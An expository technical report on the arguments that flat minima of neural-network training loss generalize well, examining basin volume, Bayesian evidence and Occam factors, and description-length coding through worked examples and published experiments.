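# Why flat minima are said to generalize: the Bayesian, description-length and volume arguments

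## Flat minima, loss and volume: the terms and the three-step argument

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Let w be the list of weights and d the number of them, which is a few thousand in a toy network and billions in a language model. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a fixed set of n training examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the error on them falls fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

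Generalization means good performance on examples outside the training set. It needs explaining because d is often much larger than n, and a network of that size can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Many settings of w therefore fit the training data perfectly but give mostly wrong answers on new data, yet ordinary training rarely ends at them. One family of explanations is based on the shape of the error surface. Training tends to end in "flat" places, where the error hardly changes when the weights move, and these are supposed to generalize better. The arguments for this use both geometry and probability, so they need some definitions from each.

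### Loss, prior and posterior

The error that training reduces is the loss. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, the standard loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the correct answer, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) the probability that the network with weights w gives to that answer. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer costs 0.105 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, using natural logarithms. The definition covers most losses in common use. As Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out, it gives cross-entropy for a classifier, and for a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance σ² it gives the squared error divided by 2σ². Because L is an average of logarithms, exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that the network gives to all the training answers together,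 which statisticians call the likelihood.

L(w) is the training loss. The test loss is the same average over held-out examples, and it estimates the loss on new data from the same source. A minimum is a setting w* from which no small move lowers the training loss. Flatness is a property of the training loss around a minimum, but generalization concerns the test loss, so any argument from one to the other has to show how they are connected.

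Most of the arguments rely on probability. A prior is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, often a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/α for every weight. Here α is the prior's precision, and a large α keeps the weights close to zero. The distribution from which training draws its starting weights can also serve as the prior. The posterior is the prior reweighted by how well each setting of the weights fits the data, so its density at w is proportional to p(w) · exp(−nL(w)). A prior on weights also induces a prior on functions, in which each function's probability is the chance that weights drawn from the prior compute it.

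The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from another distribution P. It is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose P is uniform over some region of weight space and Q is uniform over a part that makes up 1/1,024 of the region's volume. The ratio Q/P is then 1,024 everywhere in that part, and the divergence is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Halving the part's volume adds one bit. This is the simplest case of the link between volume and information that the flat-minima arguments rely on.

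### Flat and sharp minima

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss near the minimum w* is the parabola L(w) = L(w*) + ½h(w − w*)², where h is the curvature. The weights that keep the loss within a tolerance ε of its minimum form an interval of width 2√(2ε/h). With ε = 0.005, the width is 0.2 for a curvature of 1 and 0.02 for a curvature of 100, so a hundredfold increase in curvature makes the interval ten times narrower. The minimum with the wider interval is called flat, and the other is called sharp.

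Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, point out that one can measure the flatness of a minimum by fixing a height ε and measuring the width, or by fixing a width and measuring how much the loss rises within it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), the usual reference for the idea, used the width and called a minimum flat when a large connected region around it has nearly constant error.

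With many weights, the Hessian H takes over from the single number h. It is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ in row i and column j. For a small displacement u from the minimum,

L(w* + u) ≈ L(w*) + ½ uᵀHu,

with no first-order term, because the slope at a minimum is zero. The Hessian has d mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and along the i-th of them the loss is again a parabola, with the eigenvalue hᵢ as its curvature. A network thus has d curvatures at each minimum, and anyone who wants to rank minima by flatness must squeeze them into one number. The largest eigenvalue is a common choice, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes. Others use the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, or the determinant, which is their product.

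These measures can rank minima differently. A two-weight minimum with curvatures 100 and 0.01 is fifty times sharper by largest eigenvalue than one with curvatures 2 and 2. But its determinant is 1 rather than 4, so the region of low loss around it has twice the area.

### The volume of a quadratic basin

Call the connected set of weights around a minimum whose loss stays within ε of it the basin. When the quadratic approximation holds and every hᵢ is positive, the basin is an ellipsoid. Along the i-th eigenvector it reaches a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/hᵢ) from the centre, by the same arithmetic as in the one-weight case. The volume of an ellipsoid is the volume of a ball of radius 1 multiplied by all of these half-widths, so

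V(ε) = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · (2ε)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2).

The fraction π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1) is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers, with Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole m. The fraction equals 2 for d = 1 (the interval from −1 to 1), π for d = 2 and 4π/3 for d = 3. The factor (2ε)^(d/2) comes from the tolerance ε, with each of the d directions contributing √(2ε). The last factor comes from the curvatures, with each direction contributing 1/√hᵢ, because det(H) = h₁h₂…h_d.

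Two minima A and B of the same network, compared at the same ε, share the unit-ball factor and the tolerance factor. Only their determinants differ, so the ratio of their volumes is V_A/V_B = √(det H_B / det H_A). When ε changes, the tolerance factor affects the volume more than the determinant does. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, write the law as V(ε) ≈ c·ε^(d/2) and observe that the exponent d/2 is the same for every such minimum, so only the constant c, which contains the curvature, can differ between them.

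Doubling every width rᵢ, which is the same as cutting every curvature hᵢ to a quarter, multiplies the volume by 2^d, because the volume is proportional to the product of the d widths. For a network with a million weights, that factor is about 10^301,030. Even a 1% increase in every width multiplies the volume by about 10^4,321. Differences in flatness that look slight on a plot can therefore correspond to enormous differences in volume, provided that they hold across most of the d directions. Doubling the widths in only ten directions multiplies the volume by 2^10, or 1,024.

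The formula breaks if any eigenvalue is zero, because the determinant is then zero and the computed volume infinite. This cannot happen in a regular model, where different weights always give different predictions and the curvature is positive in every direction. Neural networks are singular, meaning they violate these conditions, and their weights can usually move in some directions without changing the function. Volume also depends on the measure. The formula uses uniform measure, which counts every unit of weight space equally. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also use the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to a region, which is never more than 1 however far the region extends.

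### Basins and basins of attraction

Researchers use "basin" for two different sets. A basin in the sense above consists of weights whose loss is low. A basin of attraction consists of starting points, whatever their loss, from which training ends at a given minimum. For example, a model with one weight might have a loss valley ten units wide that slopes on both sides towards a narrow crack in its floor. If the crack has a curvature of 10,000, then at ε = 0.005 the basin is 0.002 units wide. The basin of attraction is the whole valley, since gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the crack from anywhere in the valley.

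Wu, Zhu and E (2017) argue in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* that networks generalize because the basins of attraction of good minima fill so much of weight space that a random starting point almost surely lies in one. They concede that this volume is a global quantity and hard to estimate, so they use the product of the largest Hessian eigenvalues as a measure of inverse volume, reasoning that a large basin often has a flat valley around its minimum. That inference fails for the crack in the valley floor, and the definitions don't establish how rare such cases are in real networks.

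### The argument in three steps

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, give the popular argument in a compact form. Flat minima that generalize well lie in wide basins with a large volume, sharp ones in narrow basins with a small volume, and so a random search is more likely to land at a good minimum. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, split this into a flat minima hypothesis, that flat minima generalize better, and a volume hypothesis, that gradient descent favours minima with large volumes. A finer division makes it easier to see where the reasoning could go wrong:

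1. A flat minimum has a basin of large volume.
2. A region of large volume holds simple functions, which generalize well.
3. Training lands in regions of low loss in proportion to their volume.

The claim that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones needs only the first two premises, at least when the argument relies on volume. The stronger claim that networks generalize because training finds flat minima, and finds them because they occupy more volume, needs all three. Each premise can be false while the others hold, and the rest of the report tests them.

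The step from flatness to volume is plain geometry for a quadratic basin with flatness defined through the determinant. It is harder to justify for networks, because many different weights can represent the same function. Consider a network with two weights that multiplies its input by w₁, replaces a negative result by zero, and multiplies by w₂. Train it on one example with input 1 and target 1, so that near the solutions the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. The curvatures are 2 and 0 at (1, 1), and 100.01 and 0 at (10, 0.1), so the second point is fifty times sharper by largest eigenvalue. The determinant is zero at both, and the strip of low loss along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove the general version: in a network of this kind with one hidden layer, every minimum with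 non-zero weights in both layers has a basin of infinite volume under uniform measure, so volume cannot rank these minima. A prior that gives distant weights little probability removes the infinity, but which basins count as large then depends on the prior.

Why should a large region hold functions that generalize? One answer starts from the prior on functions. Wilson sets out a standard bound for errors that lie between 0 and 1. Fix a prior P over a countable set of functions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, a function f satisfies

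true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a function with prior probability 2^−1,000 has a true error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. For a function with prior probability 2^−1,000,000, the added term is above 1, so the bound gives no information, though the function may still generalize well. If P is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f, functions that occupy more of weight space have tighter bounds.

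But P(f) adds up every place in weight space where f occurs, and the volume around one minimum may be a small part of that total. Fan and colleagues similarly observe that minima of one kind can each be small but have a large total volume if there are many of them. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) also objects that arguments from basin volume don't explain why solutions should differ so much in volume. The second premise needs some reason why network architectures give simple functions more volume than complicated ones.

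The third premise, usually stated as the volume hypothesis, holds by construction when weights are drawn at random until a draw fits the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) calls this procedure "Guess & Check". Gradient descent instead moves downhill from a random start. If one ignores the noise from random batches, the chance that it ends at a given minimum is the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to that minimum's basin of attraction. For the premise to hold for gradient descent, these probabilities must roughly track the volumes of the low-loss basins, at least when one compares minima that generalize well with minima that do not.

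## Bayesian evidence and the Occam factor

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to favour wide regions of low loss that does not depend on how training works. Its central quantity is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that a model gives to the training data, averaged over its prior on weights:

Z = ∫ p(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw.

A model here is an architecture together with a prior, so one architecture with two different priors counts as two models. The evidence Z is large when much of the prior's probability lies on weights that fit the data.

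David MacKay brought this idea to neural-network researchers in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). He credited the framework to Gull and Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images. MacKay separates two levels of inference. The first assumes that a model is true and infers the posterior over its weights. The second compares models. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two models are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their evidences. If both models seem equally plausible beforehand, the evidence alone ranks them.

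### One weight

Suppose a model has one weight, with a uniform prior on an interval of width Δ₀, and that after training only a narrow interval of width Δ around w* still fits the data. The integral is then roughly a height times a width:

Z ≈ exp(−nL(w*)) · Δ/Δ₀.

The first factor is the best-fit likelihood. The second is the Occam factor, named after Occam's razor, the rule that one should not prefer a complicated explanation where a simple one will do. With Δ₀ = 20 and Δ = 0.2, the Occam factor is 1/100. MacKay suggests picturing the model as a collection of submodels, here 100 of them, each covering an interval of width Δ. The data rule out all but one. The size of the factor's logarithm, here ln 100 = 4.6 nats, measures how much one learns about the weight from the data. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

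The curvature h determines Δ. Near the minimum the likelihood falls off as exp(−½nh(w − w*)²), and the area under this curve is its height times Δ = √(2π/(nh)). With n = 1,000 and h = 1, Δ is 0.079. A basin, as defined earlier, has exactly this width when its tolerance is ε = π/(4n). So the evidence also measures the width of a basin, at a tolerance that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

There is also an exact version of this accounting, which holds for any prior:

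−ln Z = (average of nL(w) over the posterior) + KL(posterior ‖ prior).

In the example the posterior is uniform on a hundredth of the prior's interval, so the KL divergence is again 4.6 nats.

### Many weights

For d weights the integral has no simple form, and the usual remedy is Laplace's approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Take a Gaussian prior of precision α, with density (α/2π)^(d/2) exp(−α|w|²/2). Multiplying it by the likelihood gives, up to a constant, exp(−C(w)), where

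C(w) = nL(w) + α|w|²/2.

This is the total training loss plus a penalty on large weights, which practitioners call weight decay. Let w* be a minimum of C. The second derivatives of C there form the matrix nH + αI, whose eigenvalues are n·h_i + α. Integrating the Gaussian along the i-th eigenvector gives √(2π/(n·h_i + α)), and the prior's constant supplies a factor √(α/2π) for the same direction. Their product is 1/√(1 + n·h_i/α). Multiplying over all directions and taking the negative logarithm gives

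−ln Z ≈ nL(w*) + α|w*|²/2 + ½ Σ ln(1 + n·h_i/α).

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the same result in terms of the combined curvatures n·h_i + α. The first term is the misfit. The other two add up to the negative log of the Occam factor, in nats. One depends on the distance of the weights from zero, and the other on how precisely the weights must be set to fit the data.

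How much each direction adds to the last term depends on how its curvature h_i compares with α/n. If h_i is much smaller, the direction adds almost nothing, because the posterior there is nearly as wide as the prior. If h_i is much larger, the direction adds about ½ ln(n·h_i/α). MacKay therefore counts the weights that the data determine by summing n·h_i/(n·h_i + α), which lies between 0 and 1 for each direction. This count can be small even for a network with millions of weights. Directions of exactly zero curvature add nothing to the formula, although the Gaussian approximation behind it can fail there.

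### A flat minimum and a sharp one

A network with two weights, α = 1 and n = 1,000 might have two minima with the same loss and the same |w|². If the first has curvatures (1, 1), its last term is ½(ln 1,001 + ln 1,001) = 6.91 nats. If the second has curvatures (1, 0.001), its last term is ½(ln 1,001 + ln 2) = 3.80 nats. The flatter minimum's term is 3.11 nats smaller, so the region around it contributes e^3.11, or about 22, times as much evidence. The ratio of uniform volumes would be about 32. The evidence ratio is smaller because the prior also limits how far the weights can move in the flat direction. The standard deviation in that direction is 1 under the likelihood alone and 0.71 with the prior included.

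A gap of 3.11 nats is easily offset by lowering the loss by 0.0031 per example or lowering |w|² by 6.2. In larger networks the curvature term can matter much more. Halving the curvature in 10,000 well-determined directions lowers that term by about 3,466 nats, which is equivalent to lowering the loss by about 0.07 on each of 50,000 examples.

The comparison also depends on the prior, even within one network. In the earlier example, the minimum with curvatures (100, 0.01) is flatter by determinant, and the one with curvatures (2, 2) is flatter by largest eigenvalue. With n = 1,000 and α = 1, their curvature costs are 6.96 and 7.60 nats, so the first minimum has about 1.9 times the evidence. With α = 100, the costs are 3.50 and 3.04, and the second has about 1.6 times the evidence. The stronger prior gives every weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so the first minimum benefits little from its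 flat direction, where the likelihood alone would allow 0.32.

### Why flexible models give each data set less probability

MacKay explains the Occam factor more generally, in terms of data sets instead of geometry in weight space. A model's evidence, summed over all possible data sets, must equal 1, so a model that can produce many data sets has to spread its probability over them. Suppose the data are ten yes-or-no labels. A rigid model can produce only four of the labellings, each with probability 1/4, while a flexible one can produce all 1,024 with equal probability. If the observed labels are among those four, the rigid model has 256 times the evidence of the flexible one, and otherwise the rigid model's evidence is zero.

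Flexibility in this sense differs from the number of weights. When MacKay fitted noisy one-dimensional data with polynomials of increasing degree, the evidence rose steeply until the polynomial could follow the data, then declined slowly. When he used bumps of a fixed width instead, adding more beyond a certain number did not lower the evidence, because the extra bumps let the model produce hardly any new curves. He generated one data set from a particular three-coefficient function, and the model family containing that function was more than a million times more probable than any of its rivals.

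High evidence alone does not make a model credible. MacKay takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data set that occurred and so has very high evidence. He answers that this hypothesis belongs to a very large class of similar ones, one for every data set that might have occurred, and that each should get a tiny prior probability. The Occam factor protects against overfitting only if the models being compared do not depend on the data.

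### The evidence of a model and the share of one basin

Laplace's approximation describes the region around one minimum, but a neural network has many minima. Smith and Le therefore divide weight space into regions around the minima and define a local evidence for each, which is the evidence integral restricted to that region. The local evidences add up to the evidence of the whole model, and each region's share of that total is its posterior probability.

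Choosing between two architectures requires the total, but the flat-minima argument compares two regions of the same network, so it needs only the local shares. In the example above, the flat minimum's share is 22 times the sharp one's, but this ratio doesn't account for how many minima of each kind there are. If the network had 1,000 such sharp minima for every flat one, the sharp minima together would hold about 45 times as much posterior probability as the flat ones.

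The total evidence includes contributions from all equivalent minima. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 100 hidden units gives every generic minimum 100! copies, about 10^158. MacKay therefore multiplies the Laplace estimate by the number of equivalent minima. For this layer, omitting that factor understates the log evidence by 364 nats, which matters when comparing layers of different widths.

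Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give an example where counting only one minimum makes the evidence estimate badly wrong. The data come from a Gaussian with mean sin(w), and the prior on w is uniform between −a and a. Because the sine repeats, widening the prior adds good and bad values of w in roughly constant proportion, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. Laplace's approximation accounts for only one solution, so its estimate keeps falling as a grows.

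The local shares give a conditional reason to expect flat regions to generalize better. If weights drawn from the prior had generated the data, the posterior probability of a region would be exactly the chance that it contains the true weights. Real data, such as labelled photographs, are not generated this way, so the argument depends on how well the functions that the prior favours match the patterns in the data.

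### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues objected to flatness measures because one can rescale a network's weights, and thereby its curvatures, without changing the function it computes. Smith and Le reply that the evidence is unaffected because one must rescale the prior as well. Suppose we replace a weight w by v = w/10. The loss has 100 times the curvature along v, since a small change in v makes a change ten times larger in w. The prior on v also has 100 times the precision, so the ratio n·h/α and the term α|w|²/2 are unchanged. A change of variables does not alter the value of an integral, so the exact evidence is the same under any smooth reparameterization of the weights. Laplace's approximation can change under a nonlinear reparameterization, as Smith and Le note in a footnote, because a Gaussian then becomes some other shape.

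Their reply covers a change of coordinates, not a choice between two settings of the same network under one prior. In the two-weight network from the previous section, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. With α = 1, the squared norms are 2 and 100.01, so the posterior density at the second point is lower by a factor of e^49. This difference comes from the prior, and a prior with different precisions for the two weights could favor the second point instead.

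### Evidence and test error in small experiments

MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, tested the idea by training a hundred small neural networks of varying complexity on one curve-fitting problem. The networks that fitted the training data best were not the ones that generalized best to a test set. He called the correlation between the evidence and the test error "extremely good", but it became "much poorer" when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, which amounts to using one precision α for every weight. He took the poorer correlation as a sign that the single-rate prior suited the problem badly. He also stated that nobody had yet established a theoretical connection between evidence and generalization error.

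MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* lists reasons why the evidence and the test error can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. The test error is noisy. Two models can also have the same best-fit curve, and so the same test error, while the one that was more flexible before the data were fitted has lower evidence. And if all the models are poor, the evidence may rank them badly. MacKay considers this last kind of failure useful because it prompts the researcher to look for a better prior.

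Smith and Le used Bayesian evidence to explain why a model that can memorize random labels still generalizes on real ones, a puzzle that Zhang and colleagues had raised for deep networks in 2016. Smith and Le reproduced the puzzle in a much simpler model, a logistic regression with 784 weights and one bias, trained on 800 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With weak weight decay, this model fitted the training labels perfectly, whether they were true or random.

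They then compared the model with a null model that gives every label probability ½. The null model has no weights and therefore no Occam factor, and its negative log evidence is 800 ln 2, or 555 nats. On random labels, the logistic regression had a higher negative log evidence than this at every strength of weight decay. Its misfit was close to zero when the decay was weak, so nearly all of the total came from the Occam factor. With true labels, the negative log evidence fell below 555 nats at intermediate strengths, and it was lowest at the same strength that gave the lowest test loss.

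This experiment is good support for using the evidence as a guide to the strength of a prior, but weaker support for the claim about flat minima. The loss of a logistic regression is convex and has a single lowest region, so the experiment compared labels and priors, not flat and sharp minima. The weakly regularized model with true labels also classified test images accurately despite having less evidence than random guessing. Its predictions were overconfident, which raises the test loss without necessarily raising the number of mistakes.

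For deep networks, Smith and Le offer only indirect evidence, a finding by Krueger and colleagues that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is higher after training on random labels. The Occam penalty is a sum over all the eigenvalues, and doubling the largest adds at most 0.35 nats, so this finding reveals little about the total.

### The dispute over evidence and generalization

Lotfi and colleagues argue that evidence and generalization come apart for a reason of principle. By the rules of probability one can write the evidence as a product over the training examples in sequence,

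ln Z = Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all earlier examples).

The sum weights all its terms equally. The late terms measure how well a model predicts a new example after learning from many others, which is close to generalization, but the early terms measure how well it predicts after seeing almost no data, which depends almost entirely on the prior.

Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from 100 observations whose average is near zero, using a Gaussian prior on the mean centred on zero. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the posterior, which has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both cases, so the predictions are almost the same. But the evidence falls by a factor of about 100, so if we read it as a forecast of test performance, the model with the wider prior looks much worse than it is.

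The same effect can reverse the ranking of two models. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They fitted one model with all nine frequencies and another with only the lowest three, giving every coefficient a prior standard deviation of 1. The nine-frequency model followed the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9 against 53.8 for the smaller model, so the data were about 65 billion times more probable under the smaller one. The larger model predicted new points better once there were more than about 50 data points, but the smaller model had the higher evidence until there were 297. Laplace's approximation is exact for these models because they are linear in their coefficients and have Gaussian noise, so an error in computing the integral can't explain the reversal.

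The prior caused the bad ranking. It allowed large coefficients at every frequency, whereas the true coefficients shrank as frequency rose. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior whose coefficients shrank in the same way, it performed well with both few and many data points. This example is consistent with MacKay's position, since the bad ranking was a sign of a bad prior. But someone with only the training set and two models to choose from cannot tell from the evidence alone that the ranking is wrong.

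On sets of small photographs, Lotfi and colleagues ranked 25 convolutional and residual neural network architectures for image recognition by their Laplace evidence and by their test accuracy. With a prior precision of 100, the two rankings agreed to some extent. The correlation became negative when they lowered the precision to 0.1 and more negative at 0.001, although the test accuracies hardly changed.

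The formula for the Occam factor accounts for much of this. When n·h_i is far above α, dividing α by 100 lowers the estimated log evidence by ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats for each such direction, whatever the architecture's accuracy. Architectures with more well-determined directions therefore lose more evidence as the prior widens. Practical versions of the approximation add further error because they replace the full Hessian with its diagonal or with blocks, and count only one minimum out of many. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the Laplace estimate for comparing architectures than on the exact evidence, which nobody could compute for these networks. It also leaves open whether flat regions within one architecture generalize better, because two minima of the same network share the same prior and the same number of weights.

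An obvious fix is to choose the precision that maximizes the evidence. This made the correlation positive over all 25 architectures together, but it remained negative among the convolutional ones when the whole network shared a single precision. A separate precision for each layer worked better, consistent with MacKay's finding about decay rates three decades earlier.

MacKay had advised researchers to search for models with higher evidence when evidence and test error matched poorly. Lotfi and colleagues warn that a wide enough search will reach priors that already encode the training set, which are another form of the Sure Thing hypothesis. In one demonstration, they placed a prior directly on curves and used a small neural network to set its average curve. They trained the network to maximize the evidence, and it overfitted the training points and made confident, wrong predictions away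 from them.

The evidence also leaves out the gain from combining the predictions of many weight settings. The exact identity above contains the average fit of single settings drawn from the posterior. Bayesian predictions combine the outputs of many settings, which can be more accurate than any one of them when the settings make different mistakes. This matters less for the flat-minima argument, because ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights.

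They propose a conditional version of the evidence, which drops the early terms from the sum and keeps those from the m-th example on. This equals the evidence of the later examples with the posterior from the first m − 1 as the prior. In the sine-wave experiment, the nine-frequency model scored highest after conditioning on most of the points. Across the 25 architectures, the conditional evidence correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision, except for the largest convolutional networks, whose probabilities were overconfident. These results give little support to the claim that flatness predicts generalization. The conditional score works because it measures predictions on examples that the model has not yet used, and it leaves out most of the penalty for narrowing the original prior, which is where the width of a minimum entered the argument.

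## Description length: how many bits the weights need

Shannon's coding theorem implies that if a sender and a receiver agree on a probability distribution, the sender can transmit an outcome of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome of probability 1/1,024 therefore takes about 10 bits. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that lets the sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, counting the bits needed for the model itself.

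Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a labelled dataset, but only the sender has the labels. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the weights of a trained network, then the information the receiver needs to correct the network's predictions. The second part takes nL(w) nats, the negative log-likelihood of the labels.

The first part, the weights, can take far more bits than sending the labels directly. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. The sender could transmit the labels of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, in 166,000 bits without any network.

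### One weight in bits

The sender wastes most of those 32 bits if the loss barely changes when the weight moves. Suppose a weight lies in an interval of width 20 and the sender rounds it to a grid with spacing δ. Naming a grid point takes log₂(20/δ) bits. Rounding shifts the weight by up to δ/2, which raises the total loss by nhδ²/24 nats on average, where h is the curvature. The sum of the code length and the added loss, both in nats, is smallest at δ = √(12/(nh)).

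With n = 1,000 and h = 1, the best spacing is 0.11 and the weight takes 7.5 bits. With h = 100, the best spacing is 0.011 and the weight takes 10.8 bits. A hundredfold increase in curvature therefore adds 3.3 bits, or one decimal digit.

The code length per weight grows by half a bit each time the number of training examples n doubles. At n = 50,000, this growth alone adds ½ log₂ n = 7.8 bits per weight. For a million weights that is 7.8 million bits, 47 times as many as it takes to send the CIFAR-10 labels directly. A large network can have a short code only if most directions in weight space are so flat that they need almost no bits. In a singular model, the learning coefficient replaces d/2 in the total (d/2) log₂ n, where d is the number of weights. Researchers have compared this coefficient with how coarsely the weights of the Pythia language models can be rounded.

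### Flat minimum search

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this saving into a training method in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and gave the full derivation in a longer paper, *Flat Minima* (1997). They call a setting of the weights acceptable if its training error is below a tolerance. They place a box around each acceptable setting, with edges parallel to the weight axes and half-width Δw_i for weight i. Everywhere in the box, the 1994 version requires the training error to stay within the tolerance, while the 1997 version requires the network's outputs on the training inputs to hardly change.

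The volume of the box is 2^d times the product of the half-widths. Up to a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is

B = −Σ log₂ Δw_i.

The sender can achieve this length by repeatedly halving the interval of allowed values, writing one bit each time to record which half contains the weight, until the remaining piece fits inside the box. If weights lie between −30 and 30, this takes at most ten bits for a box of half-width 0.1 and at most six for a box of half-width 1.

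Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compute the half-widths from the slopes of the outputs. For a network with one output o and a single input, let g_i be the absolute value of ∂o/∂w_i and let τ be the largest output change they tolerate. They require that, to first order, the combined effect of moving every weight to the edge of the box is at most τ, and that each of the d weights contributes equally to it. These conditions give Δw_i = τ/(d·g_i), so the penalty is Σ log₂ g_i plus a constant. Equal contributions matter because, among boxes of the same volume, they give the smallest average change in the output. With several training inputs, the penalty sums these terms over all of them.

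This penalty is related to the Occam factor. For the loss ½(o − y)² on one example that the network fits exactly, g_i² is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian, so the penalty is half the sum of the logarithms of those entries. Training minimizes the error plus a multiple of the penalty, and each step takes computation of the same order as an ordinary gradient calculation.

A short description of the weights does not by itself guarantee good predictions on new data. To connect the two, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber analyse a variant of the Gibbs algorithm, an idealized learner that picks a function f at random with probability proportional to G(f)·exp(−βE(f)). Here E(f) is the training error, β sets how strongly the learner favours low error, and G is a prior over functions, which may depend on the training set. They compare the learner's distribution after training on the training set with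 its distribution after training on the training and test sets together. The KL divergence of the first from the second, divided by β, is the overfitting error. The divergence in the opposite direction, divided by β, is the underfitting error. Their sum equals the average test error after training on the training set alone minus the average test error after training on both sets.

A low training error keeps the underfitting error low if the training set is informative about the test set. To keep the overfitting error low, G should concentrate on the acceptable functions with the lowest expected test error. That expected error depends on which functions are likely to have generated the data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber assume that the probability of a target function is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute it. If the outputs stay nearly the same across a large region of weight space,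 random draws often land there, so the function computed there is a probable target.

The argument thus assumes most of what the second step from volume to generalization requires. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber concede that if all targets were equally probable, no method could be expected to generalize better than one that only reduces the training error. They rely on the impression that real problems tend to have solutions that a short program could produce. They also judge a function's probability from the region near the current weights, and assume that other regions of weights that give the same function are flat too.

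Their experiments were small. In the first, a network with 20 hidden units had to tell whether a point's horizontal coordinate was positive, from 200 noisy examples. Because of the noise, the best possible error rate was 9.27%. Over ten pairs of runs, ordinary training averaged 1.22 percentage points above that rate, compared with 0.08 points for flat minimum search. The penalty also left only one hidden unit active, which is all the task needs.

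The other main tests were forecasts of the German stock index, the DAX. The score is the total size of the index changes whose direction the network predicted correctly, minus the total size of those it got wrong, as a percentage of the total size of all changes. Optimal brain surgeon, one of the rival methods, removes weights after training.

| Forecast | Training / test examples | Ordinary training | Optimal brain surgeon | Weight decay | Flat minimum search |
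|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 24 / 68 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Monthly | 228 / 100 | 41.6 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
| Weekly | 320 / 100 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 21.3 |

On the quarterly task, flat minimum search's lead over weight decay is negligible compared with the spread of its seven runs, which ranged from 39.7 to 47.7. Its lead on the weekly task is large, and pruning alone does not explain it, because weight decay removed about as many weights there. But each task had a single test period of at most 100 points, which is little evidence for a general claim about flatness.

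### Noisy weights and bits back

The grid and the box both require a choice of precision for each weight. A year earlier, in 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, had made precision something that training itself adjusts. They replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q, whose mean and variance both change during training. The sender and receiver agree on a prior P beforehand. The message then works as follows:

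1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value from Q. Suppose that P is uniform over 2^20 finely spaced values and Q is uniform over 2^13 of them. The draw uses 13 random bits.
2. The sender transmits the value with the code for P, which takes 20 bits.
3. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with these weights, so the receiver can work out all the correct answers.
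4. The receiver, who now has the full training set, runs the same learning algorithm and obtains Q. Knowing Q and the value drawn from it, the receiver can recover the 13 random bits.

The 13 bits could have been any other message that the sender wanted to deliver, so they do not count towards the cost of the weight. The net cost is 20 − 13 = 7 bits. Doubling the fineness of the values would add one bit to both numbers and leave the difference unchanged. In general the net cost is the KL divergence of Q from P, so the total is

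KL(Q ‖ P) + (average of nL(w) over Q).

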